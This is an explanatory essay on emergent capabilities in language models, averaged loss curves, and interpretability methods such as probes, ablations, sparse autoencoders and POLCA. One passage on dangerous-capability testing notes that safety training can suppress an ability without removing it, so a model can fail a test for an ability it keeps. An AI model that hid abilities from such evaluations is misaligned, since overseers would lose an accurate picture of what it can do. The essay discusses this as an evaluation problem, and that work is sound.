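# Can mechanistic interpretability settle whether a new capability has emerged, and what do averaged loss curves hide?

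## What are a loss curve, a capability and an internal mechanism?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly estimating what is likely to come next. Developers track its training mainly through the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text on average. The loss tends to fall smoothly and predictably, but particular abilities can develop differently. For example, several models in a series may fail at adding three-digit numbers before a larger one succeeds. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, lets researchers look for such changes within the model as well. Whether it can settle that a new ability has appeared depends partly on how key terms are defined, and the literature uses several of them loosely.

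### From one prediction to a loss curve

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. At each position, it uses the tokens so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its computations, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) note in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that many people did not expect this training to produce syntax, working code and factual recall.

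Cross-entropy loss turns the probability into a penalty. If the model gave the actual next token a probability p, the penalty is −ln p. That comes to zero when p is 1, to 0.69 when p is one half, and to 4.61 when p is one in a hundred. The aggregate loss over a test text of N tokens is the mean of these penalties:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token, the vertical bar means "given the tokens before it", and the sum runs over all N tokens. The loss never reaches zero on ordinary text, because nobody could predict every next word.

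Suppose a test set contains only four tokens to predict, three from ordinary prose and one that is the answer to "23 + 45 =". The table gives invented figures for two checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at two moments in training.

| Token to predict | Probability, earlier checkpoint | Loss | Probability, later checkpoint | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.22 | 1.51 |
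| sat | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| full stop | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 68 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| **Average** | | **1.96** | | **0.79** |

The per-example losses show that the arithmetic token accounts for almost all of the improvement. The two averages alone are consistent with many other explanations, including a modest gain on every example. Real test sets are far larger. If answers to sums made up one token in 100,000, the same rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.90 would lower the average loss by 0.000045, which is too small to see on a plot.

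*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explains how smooth loss can coexist with sudden abilities. Any one task is a "tiny slice" of everything the model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss changes slowly. The paper compares this to weather, where single days vary much more than seasonal averages do.

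### Training steps and model size

The horizontal axis of a loss curve usually shows either training time or scale. Researchers measure training time in steps or tokens processed during a single run, so each point shows the same model at a different checkpoint. They measure scale by the number of parameters (also called weights) or by the total computation used in training. Each point on a scaling curve is a separate model, usually tested after its training ends.

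*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, plots loss during training for models of several sizes. Each curve follows one model as it trains for longer, so the plot shows how loss changes with both training time and model size. Both relationships are predictable. Ganguli and colleagues describe loss as following a power law in model size, data and computation, with only tiny deviations over several orders of magnitude. A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

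A sudden gain across model sizes doesn't establish that there was a sudden gain during training, or the reverse. If a small model fails a test and a large one passes it, the large model may still have improved gradually over thousands of training steps while nobody was testing it. Conversely, a sudden gain in mid-training won't show up on a scaling curve if every model in the series has made the gain by the end of its run. Ganguli and colleagues distinguish the two cases in a footnote. Their own examples concern model size, while the sudden gains then known within single training runs came from small algorithmic tasks and were called "grokking".

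Researchers who study internal mechanisms tend to look at changes during training rather than across model sizes. Successive checkpoints of one run have the same components, so researchers can follow a given component through time. The components of a 13-billion-parameter model don't correspond one-to-one with those of a 175-billion-parameter model.

### Emergence and three-digit addition

The best-known definition of emergence in language models is based on scale. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a scaling curve, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. They also call this pattern a "phase transition", a term from physics. Their definition concerns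 only a model's outputs. Some authors, such as Krakauer and colleagues, would reserve the word "emergent" for cases in which new internal representations accompany the success.

Three-digit addition became the standard illustration. Brown and colleagues tested each model on 2,000 random problems, phrased as questions in plain English and preceded by a few worked examples in the prompt. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. According to the summary by Ganguli and colleagues, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the full GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got 80%.

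To check whether the largest model had simply memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 test problems and found 17. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which looks more like a flawed calculation than a missing memorised answer. That inference is reasonable but indirect, because it relies on a pattern of mistakes to identify the mechanism.

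The scale at which an ability appears can change, as Wei and colleagues warned. They pointed to 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3, at almost three times the size, did not. By 2025 three-digit sums were easy for small models. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) measured between 98.5% and 100% accuracy in four open models, three of which had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, although none of the sums in this test required carrying. The apparent threshold also depends on the scoring rule. On six tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, cross-entropy loss improved with scale even among small models whose accuracy did not, and researchers still dispute how much of a typical jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring.

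A capability here means something a model can do reliably under suitable conditions, whether or not it does so on a given test. It therefore differs from a test score. GPT-3, for example, added less accurately when the prompt contained one worked example or none than when it contained more. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, add that safety training can suppress an ability without removing it, so a model can fail a benchmark for an ability it still has. They find no settled conception of capability in the field and sketch several. On one, a model can add if its outputs match true addition over a stated range of inputs. On another, it can add if some part of the network can perform addition, even if that part is seldom active. The same model can meet one of these conditions and not the other.

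### Looking inside a model

When a model processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Unlike the model's weights, the activations change from text to text. A representation is a pattern of activations that encodes something about the input, such as the language of a sentence or the last digit of a number.

Neurons, the single entries in that list, often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned to studying features. A feature is a component of a representation that tracks one property of the input. It is often a direction in activation space, in practice a particular weighted mix of many neurons. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set the demanding standard that a feature's activity should predict the property and that changing this activity should change the model's behaviour accordingly.

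A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding features without deciding in advance what to look for. It is a small second network that rewrites a list of activations h as a much longer list z in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds h from z. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a charge for every active entry:

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

D is the rebuilding step, and λ sets how heavily activity counts. The long list works like a dictionary. Each input uses only a few entries, and many entries match recognisable concepts. Some entries do not correspond to anything the model uses, and Barez and colleagues caution that many may be illusory.

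A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose main components are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and MLPs are blocks of neurons that transform the information at each position. A full description of a circuit gives its components, the connections between them and what each one does.

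Researchers also use probes and ablations to test claims about features and circuits. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the activations. If a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether a sum ends in 8, that layer contains the information. In an ablation, researchers remove or disable a component and see which behaviours get worse. If addition gets much worse and nothing else does, the component matters for addition in particular. An ablation with no effect is harder to interpret, because other components may compensate.

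Throughout the field, finding information in a model does not establish that the model uses it. A layer may carry the last digit of a sum as a by-product that no later layer uses, and a probe would still detect it. Barez and colleagues therefore count probing alone as correlational evidence and require an intervention before they call a finding mechanistic.

Earlier probing work had recovered the separate digits of numbers from the activations of language models, but had not tested whether the models calculate with them. Baeumel and colleagues first looked for MLP neurons whose activity separated sums according to a single column, such as neurons that behaved alike whenever the units were 7 + 1. This step also finds information without testing whether the models use it.

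They then intervened on the units-digit neurons. They recorded these neurons' activity while a model computed 261 + 512, which is 773, and pasted it into a run on 347 + 231, which is 578. The model answered 573, which combines the hundreds and tens digits of 578 with the units digit of 773.

The intervention did not always work this well. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it produced the predicted hybrid answer in 68.5% of addition pairs for the hundreds digit, 51% for the units and 33% for the tens. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates ranged from 15% to 33.5%. The neuron groups were also large, containing about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer of the smaller model. So the neurons clearly take part in the calculation, but other parts of the model may too. The study examined finished models, so it does not show when in training this arrangement formed.

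### Why the timing matters, and three questions to keep apart

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, and often during training. A test of an earlier checkpoint would be a fair guide to a later one if abilities improved in step with the aggregate loss, but it may reveal little if an ability can appear between the two without a visible change in the loss curve. Anwar and colleagues see a risk in this combination, because predictable loss makes it easy to keep scaling models up even when unpredictable abilities make it hard to know what the next model will do. Barez and colleagues raise a related problem for models that go on learning after release, where an evaluation describes "a previous snapshot rather than the model that is actually running". They add that behavioural tests can confirm that an ability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. A method that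 detected a mechanism as it formed would therefore be valuable, provided it worked on the abilities that people worry about and not just on arithmetic.

Arguments about emergence often merge three questions that can have different answers.

- Is the ability new? Outputs bear on this most directly, but an earlier failure may reflect a poor prompt or a suppressed ability.
- Is the mechanism new? A score can rise because an existing circuit grows stronger or becomes easier to trigger. A model can also replace a memorised table with a general procedure while its score on familiar problems stays where it was.
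- Was the change abrupt? The answer depends on the axis, on the measure and on how closely spaced the measurements are. It can also differ between ability and mechanism, since a circuit might take shape over many steps and affect the score only when it is nearly complete.

The largest GPT-3 model could do sums that the smaller ones could not, at least on that test. The only hint about the mechanism comes from its failures to carry digits. Because Brown and colleagues had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap, we can't tell from the scores whether accuracy jumped at some point in between or rose steadily.

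## How can many abrupt gains add up to a smooth loss curve?

Unlike GPT-3's addition scores, a loss curve need not have gaps, because developers can record the loss at every training step. But the curve may look the same whether the underlying skills improved suddenly or gradually, as a small calculation shows.

### Ten skills and three timings

Suppose a test covers ten skills, each of which accounts for a tenth of the data. The loss on each skill starts at 1, ends at 0 and follows a logistic curve, which is flat, then steep, then flat again:

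ℓᵢ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp((t − mᵢ)/50))

Here t is the training step, mᵢ is the midpoint of skill i's drop, and the scale, 50, sets how sharp the drop is. At this scale, each skill's loss takes about 220 steps to fall from 90% of its initial value to 10%. The rows of the table differ only in how far apart the ten midpoints are.

| Steps between midpoints | Steps for the average to fall from 90% to 10% | Steepest slope of the average, per step | Shape of the average |
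|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | 0.005 | One sharp drop |
| 100 | 812 | 0.001 | Almost straight ramp |
| 500 | 4,000 | 0.0005 | Staircase |

If the losses on all ten skills drop together, the average loss follows the same curve as each of them. With midpoints 100 steps apart, one skill's loss is finishing its drop while the next is halfway and another is starting. The average therefore falls at a nearly constant rate, and its slope in the middle of the decline varies by only about 0.2% either way. With midpoints 200 steps apart, the slope varies by about 14% either way, which would be easy to miss on a noisy curve. At 500 steps, each drop is almost over before the next begins, so the slope is about 19 times steeper during a drop than between drops.

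### Why timing sets the width

The rate at which a skill's loss falls, −ℓᵢ′(t), is never negative and adds up to 1 over the whole run. It therefore has the form of a probability distribution over training steps, giving the share of the skill's total improvement that happens at each step. The slope of the average is the average of the ten individual slopes, so it is a mixture of ten such distributions. A standard result, the law of total variance, gives the spread of a mixture:

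variance of the average's drop = mean variance of the individual drops + variance of the midpoints

A logistic drop of scale s has variance π²s²/3, which is about 8,225 when s is 50. Ten midpoints spaced Δ steps apart have variance 8.25Δ², which is 82,500 when Δ is 100. The timing of the drops therefore accounts for 91% of the ramp's variance, and their width for 9%. In the staircase, timing accounts for 99.6%. Making every skill's drop instantaneous would barely narrow either curve. When the skills have unequal weights or unequal gains, the same formula holds if each skill is weighted by its share of the total fall.

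The formula gives only the overall width of the drop. Whether separate steps are visible depends on how large the gap between neighbouring drops is compared with the width of each one.

A researcher who looks for sudden drops in the averaged loss will miss abrupt gains that are staggered and overlap, because together they produce a smooth curve. Gains that happen at the same moment do produce a sudden drop, but it doesn't show how many skills were involved, so the researcher might mistake ten abilities for one.

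A smooth loss curve is compatible with hidden abrupt gains but does not prove that there are any, because ten skills that each improved gradually along the ramp would produce exactly the same average as the ten abrupt ones.

### Dilution

A single abrupt gain can also disappear without any others to overlap with, as in the earlier example of sums that made up one token in 100,000. Even a gain on a hundred times as many tokens can be hard to see. Suppose a model suddenly improves by 2 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) on 0.1% of tokens. That is a large change for those tokens. It means that the probability of the right answer rose about sevenfold, for instance from 0.10 to 0.74. The average loss moves by

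0.001 × 2 = 0.002 nats

For a model whose average loss is 2 nats, this change of 0.002 nats is one part in a thousand. Sampling error can be just as large. If losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average loss over a million randomly chosen tokens has a standard error of 0.002 nats. Testing every checkpoint on the same tokens removes much of this noise, but the training loss, which developers watch most closely, is measured on different text at every step.

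Dilution and staggering usually act together. A model that learns thousands of rare skills at different times lowers its average loss in thousands of tiny steps. This alone doesn't explain why the steps add up to the regular power law that researchers observe.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an answer. They were influenced by work on abrupt changes in small networks, including the conjecture by Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum that smooth loss curves average over many such changes. Their model supposes that what a network learns comes in discrete units, or quanta, each of which is a piece of knowledge or a skill that the network either has or lacks. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first. Finally, the frequencies follow a power law, with the k-th most common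 quantum being needed on a fraction of examples

p_k ∝ k^(−(1+a))

for some positive number a. Many natural frequencies have roughly this form, including those of words in a language.

To derive the loss, suppose that each example depends on one quantum. Its loss is b if the network lacks that quantum and c if the network has it, with c lower than b. After the network has learned the K most common quanta, the average loss is

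L = c + (b − c) × (sum of p_k over all k greater than K)

An integral approximates the sum:

∫ x^(−(1+a)) dx, from K to infinity, = K^(−a)/a

So the remaining loss, L − c, is proportional to K^(−a). Each quantum causes an abrupt drop on the examples that need it, but the total loss still follows a power law. The integral is a good approximation even for modest K. With a = 0.4 and K = 100, it is within about 0.4% of the exact sum.

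Two further assumptions turn this into a scaling law. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, K is proportional to model size N, and the remaining loss falls as N^(−a). If the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, learning K quanta takes a number of steps S proportional to K^(1+a), so the loss falls as S^(−a/(1+a)).

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem designed to have this structure. Each input is a string of bits, some of which specify which of 500 subtasks to perform. The other 100 bits are data. In each subtask, the network must compute the parity of three particular data bits, that is, whether an odd number of them are 1. It has to learn from examples which three bits matter. With a = 0.4, the most common subtask made up about a third of the examples, and the hundredth most common about 0.05%.

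The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the overall loss declined smoothly, roughly as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work in a real neural network, but not that language has the required structure, because the researchers built the separate skills and their frequencies into the data.

This model's power law of frequencies is a strong assumption. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, suggest where it might come from. If complex skills are built from simpler ones, there are a few basic skills that many examples need, and many specialised skills that few examples need. If, for example, each extra level of specialisation doubles the number of skills and divides the frequency of each by 2.3, both quantities change exponentially with level. Frequency therefore falls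 as a power of rank, with 1 + a = log 2.3 / log 2, or about 1.2.

Minniti and colleagues found mixed support when they trained networks on artificial data with this hierarchy. When they varied the size of the network, the fitted exponents were within 6% of the predictions. When they varied the amount of data, the errors ranged from 10% to 27%, and the exponents depended heavily on which stretch of training was fitted. In one run the predicted exponent was 0.25, but the earlier half of the fitted stretch gave 0.43 and the later half 0.12. A curve can look straight on logarithmic axes over a limited range without following a stable power law.

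### Measuring the smoothing

Minniti and colleagues also measured how much averaging broadens a drop in loss. They trained a small network on 64 parity tasks, each depending on two of 32 bits, and added 32 irrelevant bits to the input. The most common task was 64 times as frequent as the rarest. Because the researchers knew every task, they could track each one's loss separately on unseen data.

The loss on individual tasks collapsed at different times, and the network had learned all 64 by about step 13,700. The weighted average fell much more smoothly, with a transition 22.6 times as broad as the median task's. In the ten-skill ramp above, the average took only 3.7 times as long to fall as the loss on a single skill.

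The model tended to learn more frequent tasks earlier. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean it learned tasks exactly in order of frequency. Two repetitions with new starting weights gave −0.77 and −0.71, and two more in which the researchers changed which tasks were common gave −0.71 and −0.63. Frequency clearly affects when the model learns a task, but so does something else about the individual tasks.

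In another experiment, each task combined two parities, one unique to that task and one shared by eight tasks. The output was 0 if both parities were 1, and otherwise it was 1. A network that has learned neither parity can get the loss down to 0.81 bits by always giving 1 a probability of 75%. If it has learned one parity, it can be certain of the output when that parity is 0 but faces even odds when it is 1, so its lowest possible average loss is 0.5 bits. A network that has learned both can reach zero loss.

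The loss on one task followed this staircase. The network learned the task's own parity by about step 750, and the loss then stayed near 0.5 bits for more than 10,000 steps until the network learned the shared parity. So even the loss on a single task can fall in several separate drops. With twenty components instead of two, the curve might have looked gradual. This was one task in one run, and Minniti and colleagues point out that matching the predicted levels does not establish that the network computes the two parities separately inside.

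### Why learning can be sudden, and why skills take turns

The ten-skill example assumed logistic drops, and an older result shows how they can arise. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks with several layers but no nonlinear neurons. Such a network can only compute a linear function, which a single layer could also compute, but its learning dynamics are highly nonlinear.

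The reason is that the strength of each learned pattern is a product of weights in different layers. Take the simplest case, u = ab, where a is a weight in one layer and b a weight in the next. Training changes a at a rate proportional to b, and b at a rate proportional to a. If both start near zero, both change very slowly. As one grows, the other grows faster, until the pattern approaches its correct strength s and there is little error left to correct. When the two weights start equal, the equation is

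τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Its solution is a logistic curve. The time needed is roughly proportional to τ/s, so a pattern that is twice as strong in the data takes about half as long to learn. Small random starting weights gave nearly the same curves. A nonlinear network also behaved similarly on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the problem.

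A model with only one layer has no product and no delay. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares this case with a two-layer model. In the single-layer model, every pattern begins to improve at once, fastest at the start, and then levels off. In the two-layer model, each pattern improves suddenly after a delay. Distinct stages appear only if the patterns' learning times differ enough, which is the same condition that separated the staircase from the ramp.

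Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, applied the same mathematics to the parity tasks of the quantization model. They gave their simplified model the skills ready-made, so that it only had to learn how strongly to use each one. The strength R_k of skill k, as a fraction of its target S, is

R_k/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) exp(−2η p_k S T))

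where R_k(0) is the starting strength, η the learning rate, p_k the frequency of the skill and T the training time. Because p_k multiplies T, a skill that is ten times rarer starts to rise ten times later and also takes ten times as long to rise.

This explains why a curve might show a few early steps and then become smooth. Suppose a = 0.4 and every skill starts at a millionth of its target strength. Each skill's rise from 10% to 90% of its target then takes about 32% of the time the skill took to reach its midpoint. The second skill's midpoint comes 2.6 times as late as the first's, which leaves an obvious gap. The sixth skill's midpoint comes only 29% later than the fifth's, which is less than the duration of the fifth skill's rise. From there on, the rises overlap more and more.

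Nam and colleagues fitted one constant to a real two-layer network trained on a single skill and used it to predict when a network trained on five skills would learn each one. A small transformer also learned the skills at times that followed the predicted power law. Their model was less accurate about the end of each rise. The real networks took longer to finish than it predicted, because they used several neurons for each skill and those neurons developed at different speeds. The apparently single rise in each skill is therefore a sum of staggered rises, and whether a gain counts as one event depends on how finely the researcher divides it.

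These solvable models are designed so that the skills don't interfere with one another. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a related result without that restriction. Their two-layer networks have nonlinear neurons, which can be drawn towards several components of the target function at once. The p-th component has weight proportional to p^(−β), with β above one half. By their theorem, the network makes almost no progress on this component until a time proportional to p^β, and then learns it in a window that is short compared with the wait.

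As with the quanta, the remaining error is a sum over the components the network has not yet learned. After it has learned K components, the remaining squared error is proportional to K^(1−2β), and K grows as t^(1/β), so the total error follows a power law in time until the network runs out of neurons. Ren and colleagues deliberately chose a kind of neuron for which learning begins with a long plateau, and they assumed random inputs and components at right angles to one another. The theorem therefore strongly supports the claim that abrupt gains can sum to a smooth curve, but gives weaker support to the claim that gains in language models are abrupt.

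### Dominoes

In the models of Nam and colleagues, skills develop in parallel, each at a pace set by its own frequency. But in *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other, and the rare task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the expected ten times. It began to improve rapidly just after the network had finished learning the common one. They called this the domino effect.

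The explanation lies in the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. The simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, so a rare skill produces small but steady changes from the beginning. Other rules rescale the changes. In the extreme case, SignGD, every weight moves by the same amount and the gradient determines only the direction. While errors on the common skill are large, they determine the direction in which almost every weight moves. Once the network has learned the common skill, errors on the rare skill determine the direction, and the network learns it in full-size steps. Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, behaves somewhere between stochastic gradient descent and SignGD.

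Liu and colleagues simplified this into a domino model, in which a network starts learning each skill when it finishes the previous one, and every skill takes equally long. The n-th skill is then finished at a time proportional to n, rather than to 1/p_n as in the quantization model. So even with the same skills and frequencies, the remaining loss falls as S^(−a) in the domino model and as S^(−a/(1+a)) when quanta are learned in parallel. With a = 0.4, halving the remaining loss takes about 5.7 times as many steps in the domino model and 11.3 times as many in the parallel one.

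In the domino model, the model starts learning one skill when it finishes another, so the average loss is always falling and its curve has no plateaus. If the loss on each skill falls at a constant rate, the curve is a chain of straight segments, each less steep than the one before because it belongs to a rarer skill.

When Liu and colleagues trained networks on the 500-subtask parity problem with the best-performing settings of Adam, the results fell between the two predictions. Results from large language models are also inconclusive. The quantization model predicts that loss improves more slowly with data than with model size, while the domino model predicts equal exponents for the two. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study estimated exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, but a later reanalysis put the exponent for data at 0.37.

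Besides frequency and the optimiser, the order depends on how the skills are related, because some are easier to learn once the network has others. Minniti and colleagues tested this with 48 functions arranged in pairs of levels, where each second-level function ("child") was defined using a first-level one ("parent"). When children were 1.1 times as frequent as parents, the network always learned the parent first. When they were five times as frequent, it learned the child first in 73 of 96 comparisons. The functions were the same in both cases, so the network could learn a child without first learning its parent if the child was frequent enough in the data.

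### When gains and losses cancel

The variance argument assumes that no skill gets worse, because a slope that changes sign is not a probability distribution. If some skills do get worse, the average can stay flat even while every skill changes. For example, if five skills improve by 0.2 and five others get worse by 0.2, their average does not change.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern across models of different sizes. They evaluated 56 language models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and on five smaller sets of questions. They scored each answer as −(1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave to the correct option, relative to the other options listed. Unlike a count of right answers, this score reflects small improvements that leave the chosen answer unchanged.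 They then grouped the questions by difficulty.

With scale, performance on hard questions fell and then recovered, while performance on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. As performance on hard questions fell, the two trends roughly cancelled out and the overall score stagnated. The overall score then rose sharply, starting at about the scale where performance on easy questions began to improve for the second time.

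One of the hard questions is to complete "heat doesn't flow from". The smaller models assigned an average probability of 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the negation, and only 0.18 to the correct "cold to hot without external energy". Wu and Lo suggest that a somewhat larger model can do worse on such a question because it has learned enough to answer the simpler question but not enough to account for the "doesn't".

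Part of the opposition between the groups may come from how the researchers formed them. They defined a question's difficulty by the scores of the same small and medium models whose trends they then plotted. Suppose the smallest models spread their probability evenly across the answers, while somewhat larger models make confident guesses, often the same ones. Questions on which the shared guess happens to be right would be put in the easy group and show a rise, and the others would be put in the hard group and show a fall. Sorting the questions with a separate set of models would test this. This effect would not by itself explain why the trends later reverse.

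Wu and Lo also used the groups to forecast the take-off from the models below the threshold. They fitted one curve to those models' performance on the easy questions and another to their performance on the hard ones, then averaged the two. The forecasts beat a standard method on the three datasets they tested. But they chose how flexible to make each curve after seeing the shapes that the groups tend to follow, so the method still needs to be tested on a benchmark whose take-off nobody has yet observed.

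Their results concern benchmark scores across models, not the aggregate loss during training, but something similar can happen within one training run, at least in a toy model. When Liu and colleagues simulated more skills than the model had dimensions, the skills had to share directions in weight space. Some improved and then declined, and some ended up worse than chance because learning a more common skill pushed the weights in the wrong direction for them.

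Cancellation can also make gradual changes look like a sudden gain. If performance slowly improves on one group of questions and slowly worsens on another, the average can stay flat, then climb once the worsening trend reverses.

### Tokens in real language models

Researchers know which skills an artificial task requires, so they can check whether each gain was abrupt. Nobody has a list of the skills that ordinary text requires, so Michaud and colleagues looked at single tokens. They recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for each of the Pythia models, a series of openly available language models of different sizes trained on the same data. The mean loss of the six smaller models followed a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083, but the seventh and largest model departed from it.

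The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, as in the simple picture, but most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrowed terms from genetics, calling the tokens that improved abruptly "monogenic", since they might depend on one quantum, and those that improved gradually "polygenic", since they might depend on many. To predict the next word in a physics discussion, for example, a model may need grammar, vocabulary, facts and some sense of the argument, and each could help a little.

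This reading is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because one quantum can explain an abrupt curve and many quanta can explain a gradual one. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it might be simpler to assume the underlying process is smooth. They think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

They did test one prediction that could have failed. If the exponent of 0.083 comes from the frequencies of quanta, those frequencies should fall with rank as a power law with exponent −1.083. To estimate the frequencies, they grouped 10,000 tokens by which weights of the smallest Pythia model each token would change in training, assuming that tokens with similar effects rely on the same mechanism. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with an exponent of about −1.24.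 The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this result is consistent with the prediction but also with quite different ones.

An apparent jump in a token's loss could be a quirk of one model, because each point on the token's curve came from a single trained model. Michaud and colleagues propose training several models of each size from different random starting points and checking whether the mean loss on the token still drops sharply. A sharp drop would be good evidence that the jump is not a quirk, but a smooth decline would be ambiguous, because averaging might hide jumps that happen at slightly different sizes for different starting points. Methods such as POLCA, which breaks down the changes in loss within a single training run, do not have to average over models.

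## Where have separate gains been found beneath one loss curve?

Researchers have to divide the loss into parts to find several gains under one curve. In arithmetic the parts are obvious, because each digit of an answer has its own loss. Ordinary text has no obvious parts, so researchers have grouped examples by how their loss falls, tracked single tokens or written tests for skills chosen in advance.

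### Digits and skip trigrams

In 2022 Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers. The model always gave its answer as six digits, with a leading zero if needed. Its average loss fell with many small bumps. When they plotted the loss on each of the six digits separately, each curve had its own abrupt drop. With 15-digit numbers, they found 16 drops.

Guessing a digit at random gives a loss of about 2.3 nats, so learning one digit perfectly lowers the average loss over six digits by about 0.38 nats and over 16 digits by only 0.14. The order in which the losses for individual digits dropped changed from run to run, although the first two digits of the answer tended to drop first.

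A second task produced simultaneous gains. It required skip trigrams, which are rules that predict the next token from the current token and one earlier token, ignoring the tokens in between. The model saw a list of numbers, exactly one of which was 10 or more, followed by an end marker, and had to repeat the large number. Ten rules are enough to solve this, such as predicting 14 after the end marker if 14 appeared earlier.

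The model learned each rule abruptly, but it learned all ten at about the same time, and the average loss was less bumpy than in the addition task. This resembles the earlier calculation, in which ten skills with the same midpoint produced a single sharp drop. Nanda and Lieberum suggested that the rules were learned together, unlike the digits in addition, because the rules are equally complex while some digits are harder to learn than others.

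They conjectured that abrupt gains also happen throughout large models, one for each circuit, and that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many tiny ones. They reasoned that a circuit's components are often useful only in combination. While one component is weak, strengthening the other does little to reduce the loss, so training changes it slowly. As each improves, the other becomes more useful and progress accelerates. The product of two weights in Saxe and colleagues' model grows in the same way.

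Nanda and Lieberum were confident about their experiments but warned that extending their findings beyond toy models was "more speculative". Their best evidence from large models was the formation of induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated sequences), which causes a small bump in the aggregate loss. Barez and colleagues point out that most transitions are too small to cause a bump.

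Sometimes an abrupt gain becomes visible once researchers remove the easy examples. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers on sequences of up to 200 facts from simple algebraic systems, using symbols whose meanings changed with every sequence. By the end of a sequence, a model could answer about 90% of the questions by copying an earlier fact. On questions that ruled out copying, accuracy stayed low early in training and then rose abruptly.

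That rise could reflect several gains at once. Todd and colleagues calculated that recognising an identity element (one that leaves others unchanged, like 0 in addition) would solve 28.7% of these harder questions, and eliminating impossible answers another 39.1%. The combined accuracy does not show whether the model learned these methods together.

### POLCA: grouping examples by how they improve

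Splitting a loss curve by digit works only if researchers already know that digits matter. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduced a method that needs no list of skills, called projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA). POLCA also divides the loss on each token, to separate the several skills that a "polygenic" token may depend on.

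The first step is to choose directions in weight space. A model with 9 million weights is a point in a space of 9 million dimensions, and training moves that point. At regular intervals during training, Kangaslahti and colleagues found the direction in which the loss surface curved most sharply, excluding directions they had already chosen. This direction is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. In their arithmetic experiment, they collected 50 directions, one every 200 steps. They then discarded any along which the average loss rose over the whole run, because these probably reflected oscillation rather than learning.

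The second step is to assign each token's change in loss to the directions. Between two checkpoints, the contribution of one direction is approximately

(slope of the token's loss along the direction) × (distance the weights moved along it)

plus a small correction for curvature. If the slope is −2 and the weights move by 0.1, for example, the contribution is −0.2. Adding up these contributions over time gives a separate curve for each token and direction. Fifty directions cover only a sliver of the weight space, so a token's curves need not add up to its actual loss.

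In the third step, the researchers removed the tokens whose curves rose and used a clustering algorithm to group the remaining tokens with similar curves. They did this separately for each direction, so one token can belong to several groups.

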